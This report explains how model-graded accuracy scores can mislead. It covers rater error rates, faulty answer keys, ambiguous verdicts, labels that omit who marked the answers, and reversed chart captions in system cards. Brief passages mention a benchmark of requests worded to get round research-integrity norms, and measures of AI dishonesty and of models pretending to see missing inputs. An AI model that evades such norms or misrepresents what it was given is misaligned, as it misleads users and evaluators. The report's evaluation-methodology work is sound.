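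If a rater is more lenient in Hindi, it passes more right answers and more wrong ones, so its sensitivity rises and its specificity falls. A developer who checked the rater only in English would report higher accuracy in Hindi than in English, even if the answers were equally good. In the experiment, though, the raters scored overall quality and safety, and the effect may be much smaller when a rater compares a short answer with a reference. The two newer chat models that the researchers tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, had the same bias, but both are well behind the best raters of late 2026.

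### Wrong reference answers

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. They rewrote the references by hand, including all the steps, before using the questions in their own study.

They also gave the raters references that had been edited to make them wrong. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement with the experts was κ = 0.21 with these references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.50 with a reference for a completely different question. A plausible mistake is more harmful because the rater uses it to fail correct answers. Raters occasionally identified the reference as wrong and passed a correct answer anyway, so the effect of an error in the answer key also depends on the rater's own knowledge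 and how closely it follows the key.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, are faulty. If the reference answers for those items are wrong and the rater grades against them, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, so more than half of its apparent errors could be errors in the test. A further gain of one or two points could come from better answers or from matching more of the wrong reference answers.

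### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some answers can reasonably be rated either "correct" or "incorrect". Suppose a model is asked how many people live in Paris and says about 11 million. That is far too high for the city proper but reasonable for the urban area. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. When people have to choose one verdict, their choices depend partly on how they handle ambiguous cases, and a model may handle those cases differently without being a worse rater.

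Suppose people mark 100 answers to check two raters, P and Q. On 70 answers only one verdict is defensible, and people give it. On the other 30, both verdicts are defensible, and people give the more favorable one.

| | Rater P | Rater Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on the 70 clear answers | 60 | 68 |
| Verdict on the 30 ambiguous answers | Correct | Incorrect |
| Agreement with people's choices | 90% | 68% |
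| Defensible verdicts | 90% | 98% |

P scores much better than Q on the usual measure, but P makes ten real mistakes and Q makes two. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people to select every verdict they consider reasonable, which shows that Q is the better rater. People can also be given an option such as "maybe" for answers on which both verdicts are reasonable.

Forced choices alone can't show which answers are ambiguous. For each item, Guerdan and colleagues write the shares of people's choices as

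O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* describes which verdicts people would accept after careful thought, with some accepting only one and others accepting both. E adds careless errors, F describes how people choose when they accept both verdicts, and O is the result the researcher sees. Suppose 60% of people mark an answer correct. O is the same whether 60% think the answer is clearly correct and 40% think it is clearly wrong, or everyone accepts both verdicts and 60% happen to choose "correct".

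Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Raters chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the researchers' own method. The tasks included rating toxicity and helpfulness, on which people often disagree for good reasons. Short factual questions should cause less trouble, but in *No Free Labels*, which used finance and mathematics questions, the three experts reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure on 14% of the responses. Krumdick and colleagues left those responses out of their analysis.

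An ordinary accuracy score depends on how ambiguous answers are counted. If 40 of the 70 clear answers in the example are correct, accuracy is 40% when the 30 ambiguous answers count as incorrect and 70% when they count as correct. A better rater can't narrow that range. The developer has to decide whether a figure for the urban area is an acceptable answer to a question about Paris, or rewrite the question.

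### When a result carries over to new material

A developer who has checked a rater on one set of outputs can use it on another if the rater's sensitivity and specificity stay about the same, even if the rated model's accuracy changes. But a harder set often changes the rater's error rates too, because a rater without reference answers does worse on questions it can't answer itself.

For an accuracy score to apply to new items, they need to resemble the tested ones in language, answer length, whether they have one acceptable answer or many, and how many are ambiguous or beyond the rater's knowledge. It also matters whether the labels can be guessed from features such as length, as Chen and colleagues could often do. The rater has to see the same kind of material, with equally reliable references. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, adds that a check applies to the rater's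 whole set-up, including the model version, prompt, marking criteria, scale, randomness setting and pass mark. Changing any of these calls for a new check.

The test outputs should also come from a similar kind of author to the outputs the rater will be used on. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, compared a model's pass-or-fail verdicts with people's. Agreement (κ) was 0.60 on 30 solutions written by people and 0.40 on 15 written by models. The difference could be due to chance with so few solutions, but a high agreement rate on human exam papers is weak support for using the rater on a model's answers.

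To claim that users will see similar accuracy, the developer has to keep more conditions the same. The test questions have to be a fair sample of what users ask, with no filter that removes the easy ones, and the model has to have the same tools and settings in use as in the test. On the *HALLUHARD* questions, Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was twice as high without web search as with it.

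A few answers of known quality can show whether a rater still works on new material. *GPBam* (2026), which uses German public law exams, gives its raters three such answers for every case. The reference solution should score near the top, while the solution to a different case and a text that only repeats the facts should score near the bottom. A rater that misplaces any of them isn't ready for that case. Passing is weaker evidence, because most real answers fall between these extremes.

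## What a published figure says about how it was made

Readers can judge how far a score applies to new material only if its publisher explains how it was produced. A score's label is the accompanying text that explains who measured what, on what material and how. A label can fill several pages of a technical report or be as short as the word "accurate" in "90% accurate".

### Five phrases that answer different questions

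| Phrase | What it means | What a reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | The developer of the rated model published the figure | Who or what marked the answers |
| Self-rated | The rated model marked its own answers | Whether it had reference answers |
| Model-rated | Some model marked the answers | Which model, and how closely it is related to the rated one |
| Human-validated | People checked some of the rater's verdicts | How many, on which outputs and with what result |
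| Independently evaluated | Someone other than the developer ran the test | Which rater they used |

"Self-reported" and "self-rated" mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. If a developer runs code written by its model against a public set of tests and publishes the pass rate, the figure is self-reported, but an ordinary program did the rating. The opposite combination also occurs. When outside organizations evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, one of their three raters was its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

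Two figures in the same column of a leaderboard can need different labels. On Google's FACTS Leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every model's answers to the memory questions. The 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro is therefore self-reported, and the rater is closely related to the model it rated. The 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from an outside evaluator, using a rater with no known relation to Claude.

Researchers sometimes call raters "independent" when they mean only that there were several. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) checked its rating method on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using what it calls three independent raters. One was GPT-4o-mini itself, and the other two, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, belong to the same family. On average, two of these raters agreed 89.4% of the time on whether an answer was correct. This is evidence that the raters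 are consistent, but some of the agreement could come from errors they share.

The same paper relies on an earlier study for some of its human validation. To judge whether a model rightly declined to answer, it uses a modified version of that study's prompt. The earlier study compared its rater with people, but that rater was a small Llama model, whereas the default rater here is GPT-4o-mini. That comparison therefore tested a different rater with somewhat different instructions.

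Even checks on the actual rater vary in strength. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity when users word their requests to get around them. Three people independently labeled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of the test's five ways of wording a request, using the same marking rules as the two model raters. All three agreed on 88.3% of the responses, so pairs of them agreed on at most 92.2% on average. The two models agreed on 96.3% of a larger set. Some of that extra agreement could come from shared errors, which is a good reason to have the human labels as well.

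In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions about images, four people rated the appropriateness of GPT-5-mini's verdicts on 250 responses, using a five-point scale. People who see a verdict first may accept a plausible mistake that they wouldn't have made themselves. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.820 as agreement with people. This figure is hard to interpret because if the verdicts were perfect, they would all get the top rating, and ratings that never vary can't correlate with anything.

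### What an unclear label costs

An unclear label gives readers less reason to believe that a model's true accuracy is close to the published figure. The argument has four steps:

1. To get from rated accuracy to true accuracy, a reader needs the rater's sensitivity and specificity.
2. Those depend on the rater, the rated model, the test material and the conditions of the rating.
3. The label leaves some or all of these out.
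4. The reader therefore can't tell which of many possible true accuracies lies behind the figure.

The first step follows from the formula for rated accuracy. The second rests on experiments such as the one with biology questions, where the same rater had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. The third is a claim about a particular label, so a reader has to check it each time. If all three hold, "90% accurate" fits very different models:

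| True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct answers passed, as a share of all | Incorrect answers passed, as a share of all | Rated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 89.3% | 0.6% | 89.9% |
| 79% | 0.98 | 0.40 | 77.4% | 12.6% | 90.0% |
| 56% | 0.98 | 0.20 | 54.9% | 35.2% | 90.1% |

In the first row, the published figure is slightly too low, so an unclear label doesn't show that a developer has inflated its score. But when the rated accuracy is 90%, the true accuracy can be at most 10 points higher, while it can be 34 points lower, as in the last row, or even lower.

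Even rough knowledge of the rater considerably narrows the range of possible true accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.90, a rated accuracy of 90% means a true accuracy between 89% and 100%. If both are at least 0.95, the range is 89% to 95%. Raters that compare short answers with carefully checked references usually make few mistakes, so a label that describes such a rater is useful even without exact error rates.

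A benchmark's name may identify the rater, as it does for the FACTS tests, but this is enough only if everyone runs the benchmark in the same way. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, for which different publishers reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because they used different software to run the test. MMLU is multiple choice and doesn't need a model to mark it, so a benchmark with a model rater has even more details that can differ. Even if the benchmark prescribes a rater, that rater's error rate can be different for each new model it rates.

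Readers who only want to know which model is better can still rely on a biased rater, as long as its error rates are about the same for every model. Nobody can assume this when two developers publish separate figures. Suppose developer A reports 90% using the rater in the table's second row, and developer B reports 87% using the rater in the top row. The true accuracies are then 79% for A and 91% for B.

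The strongest objection is that disclosure doesn't make a score valid. A developer could disclose that its model marked its own answers and passed 80% of the wrong ones, and the resulting score of 90% would still be a bad measure of accuracy. Disclosure would help readers, though, because they could combine the 80% figure with the rater's sensitivity to calculate an accuracy of 56%. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, warn of a related danger with their own system for documenting test results. Developers may present complete documentation as proof of a good test, when it shows only that someone filled in the fields.

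### What public records contain

Evaluation Cards collects published scores and flags what is missing from each record. Most of the results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that Batzner and colleagues set up to give scores from papers, leaderboards and test software a common format. On June 4, 2026, the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organizations.

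Reuel and colleagues counted 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to rerun the test. Most tests have only two such fields: the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is (missing from 93.9%), and the maximum output length (missing from 95.6%). Tests of agents need three more, and every record lacked two of those, the evaluation's plan and its limits.

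None of these fields identifies the rater, so the 96.5% is not the share of results with an unnamed rater. The audit didn't measure that share. A record could pass with no information about who marked the answers, and a record of a test that a program marked by exact match could fail because the temperature was missing. The system's list of imported fields has no entry for the rater either, although its view for researchers is supposed to show how a model rater was set up. The underlying database has an optional place for the rater's name and instructions. According to Batzner and colleagues, the program that imports results from one popular testing tool fills it in when the original log contains that information.

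The audit also compared developers with outside evaluators on 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had published results. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic fields, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%. This suggests that self-reported figures come with less documentation, although both groups' records lacked most of the basic fields. Some of the missing details may have appeared in the original publications but never been entered in the database, which accepts incomplete records.

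Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all model-benchmark pairs. That party was often an outside evaluator. Of 213 results for GPT-5, for example, 186 came from outside evaluators. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Popular benchmarks had much more overlap between sources. On MMLU-Pro, 41.4% of the models had results from at least two organizations. Some overlap may also be hidden, because the system matched benchmark names correctly in only 77.4% of a sample, and a benchmark that appears under two names is counted as two.

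In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores were more than 5% of the scale apart. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. One organization reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, and another reported 61.8%, but several models of very different sizes share that name, so the scores may be for different models. The audit doesn't show how many of the disagreements come from the rater, and many of the tests don't need a model to mark them.

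### When the label is wrong

A label can also mislead readers about what a figure measures. In April 2026, a reader noticed two charts in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, with captions that seemed to reverse the measure. One chart was captioned "Dishonesty rate" and showed Mythos Preview with the highest value, 80.0%. The other's caption seemed to mean that Mythos Preview hallucinated more than the other models in the chart. The surrounding text suggested that high values were good in both charts, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, treats them as rates of honesty and non-hallucination, so the captions were probably wrong and the data correct.

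Anthropic listed its first corrections on April 8, the day after it published the card. They concern two misspelled model names, a quotation from the wrong model, the name of an index and the findings of an outside research group. The captions aren't on the list, though Anthropic may have corrected them later.

Other parts of a label can be wrong too. In June, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication. Several charts had "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The card had also listed Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, as achieved at maximum effort when it was achieved at high effort. Publishing such corrections is good practice, since readers couldn't have found most of these errors from the numbers. To prevent reversed measures, Every Eval Ever requires each record to state whether a lower score is better.

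Measures with "non-" in their names seem especially easy to describe backwards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, but 15th for its "Non-Hallucination Rate". The article defines this rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it could have admitted ignorance, but that is the hallucination rate, where lower is better.

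The two rankings don't contradict each other once the direction is clear. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 320 wrong and declines 80, while a second answers 400 correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines 450. The first is more accurate, at 60% against 40%. But of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, the first declines only 20%, compared with 75% for the second. A headline calling either model "the most factual" would need to specify which measure it was based on.

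### Reading two claims from system cards

One of Mythos Preview's rates in the second disputed chart is 84.8%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the chart concerns "input hallucinations", in which a model misrepresents what it has been given. Half of the 1,000 prompts asked for something, such as running code, that required a tool the model didn't have. The other half referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled blank.

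The description shows that the rate does not measure factual accuracy, since a model could score 100% by always pointing out the missing file and still get most birth dates wrong. A reader can also estimate the sampling error from the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, a rate of 84.8% has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. That interval accounts only for the choice of prompts and assumes that every verdict is right. A reader also needs to know who or what decided whether each response had pretended to see a file, and how often those decisions were wrong.

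In the summary of its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, without giving a number or naming a test or rater. Such details belong in the body of the card, but news reports and other companies tend to repeat the summary. Because the claim compares two models, a reader who wants to check it also needs to know whether the rater treated both alike.

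### What the checklists ask for

Several recent checklists would give readers more information about how a figure was produced. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) begins with a survey of 33 papers that used model raters in multilingual research. The researchers compared the rater with people or reference labels in at least one language in 23 of the papers, checked only its consistency in two, and made no direct check in eight. Fifteen papers used raters from a single model family, which was GPT in ten of them.

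Some of the checks also covered only English, although the raters were used in other languages. One team built a rater for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another translated an English test into Arabic and relied on evidence that the rater agreed with people in English. Both teams could call their rater "human-validated", although nobody had compared its ratings with human ones in the languages where it was most likely to fail.

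Researchers who follow the survey's checklist therefore state in which languages they did and didn't validate the rater, and whether people evaluated at least a sample in each. They also report how they chose these evaluators, how well the evaluators knew the language, and whether the evaluators had conflicts of interest. They also state whether a simpler measure would have worked as well as a model.

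LLJ Cards, the set of 45 questions by Chehbouni and colleagues, has five cards covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the rater. The final set-up card covers the rater's version, date of access, settings and prompt structure. The trial phase card covers which models and prompts the researchers tried, whether they published the results and why they stopped. These trial details matter because a developer who tries twenty prompts can keep the one that gives its own model the best score, and even an accurate label would not reveal this if it named only the final prompt.

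Yang and colleagues, who tested the effect of replacing one rater with another, propose a shorter list of details to report. It includes the number of usable items, how often the program could read the rater's reply, and what the program recorded when it couldn't. For comparisons between two answers, it also includes how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places. If several raters vote, the report should give the number of raters and the correlation between their errors.

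None of the three lists includes a direct question about whether the rater is related to the rated model, although LLJ Cards includes the rater's family, from which a reader could often work this out. All three cover how well the rater performed, but none has separate entries for its sensitivity and specificity. The lists are also long, and 45 questions won't fit under a chart, even if someone preparing a research paper can answer them.

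### A minimal label

The formula for rated accuracy shows which details can't be left out. A label has to define "correct", describe everything that could change the rater's two error rates and, if possible, give those rates. Here is an example for an invented model whose developer had people check 200 answers:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Figure | 73.8% of answers marked correct (higher is better) |
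| Meaning of "correct" | Agrees with the reference answer and contradicts it nowhere; declining to answer counts as incorrect |
| Rated model | Model B, May version, with reasoning and without web search |
| Questions | 1,000 short factual questions in English, drawn at random from a larger set, with no filter for difficulty |
| Rater | Model R, March version; sees the question, the answer and a reference written by people; prompt published; all verdicts readable |
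| Relation between the models | Different developers; R supplied neither training data nor rewards for B |
| Human check | 200 more of B's answers to questions from the same set, marked by people who hadn't seen R's verdicts; R passed 143 of 150 correct answers and failed 45 of 50 incorrect ones |
| Corrected estimate | 74.9%, plus or minus 3.8 points (PPI++) |
| Publisher | The developer of Model B, which also ran the test |

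The human check gives four counts instead of an agreement rate, because raters with the same agreement rate can produce different accuracy figures. Readers can use the counts to calculate both error rates and repeat the correction.

The check of R also has to use Model B's own answers. If the developer used an older model's answers instead, the developer should name that model in the label so readers can decide how far to trust the correction.

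For a headline, the developer could shorten the label to one sentence: "Model B answers about 75% of short factual questions correctly (plus or minus 4 points), according to another company's model, whose ratings people checked on 200 answers." If people hadn't checked any answers, the developer could still write that Model R marked 73.8% of the answers correct, which is true whatever R's error rates are.
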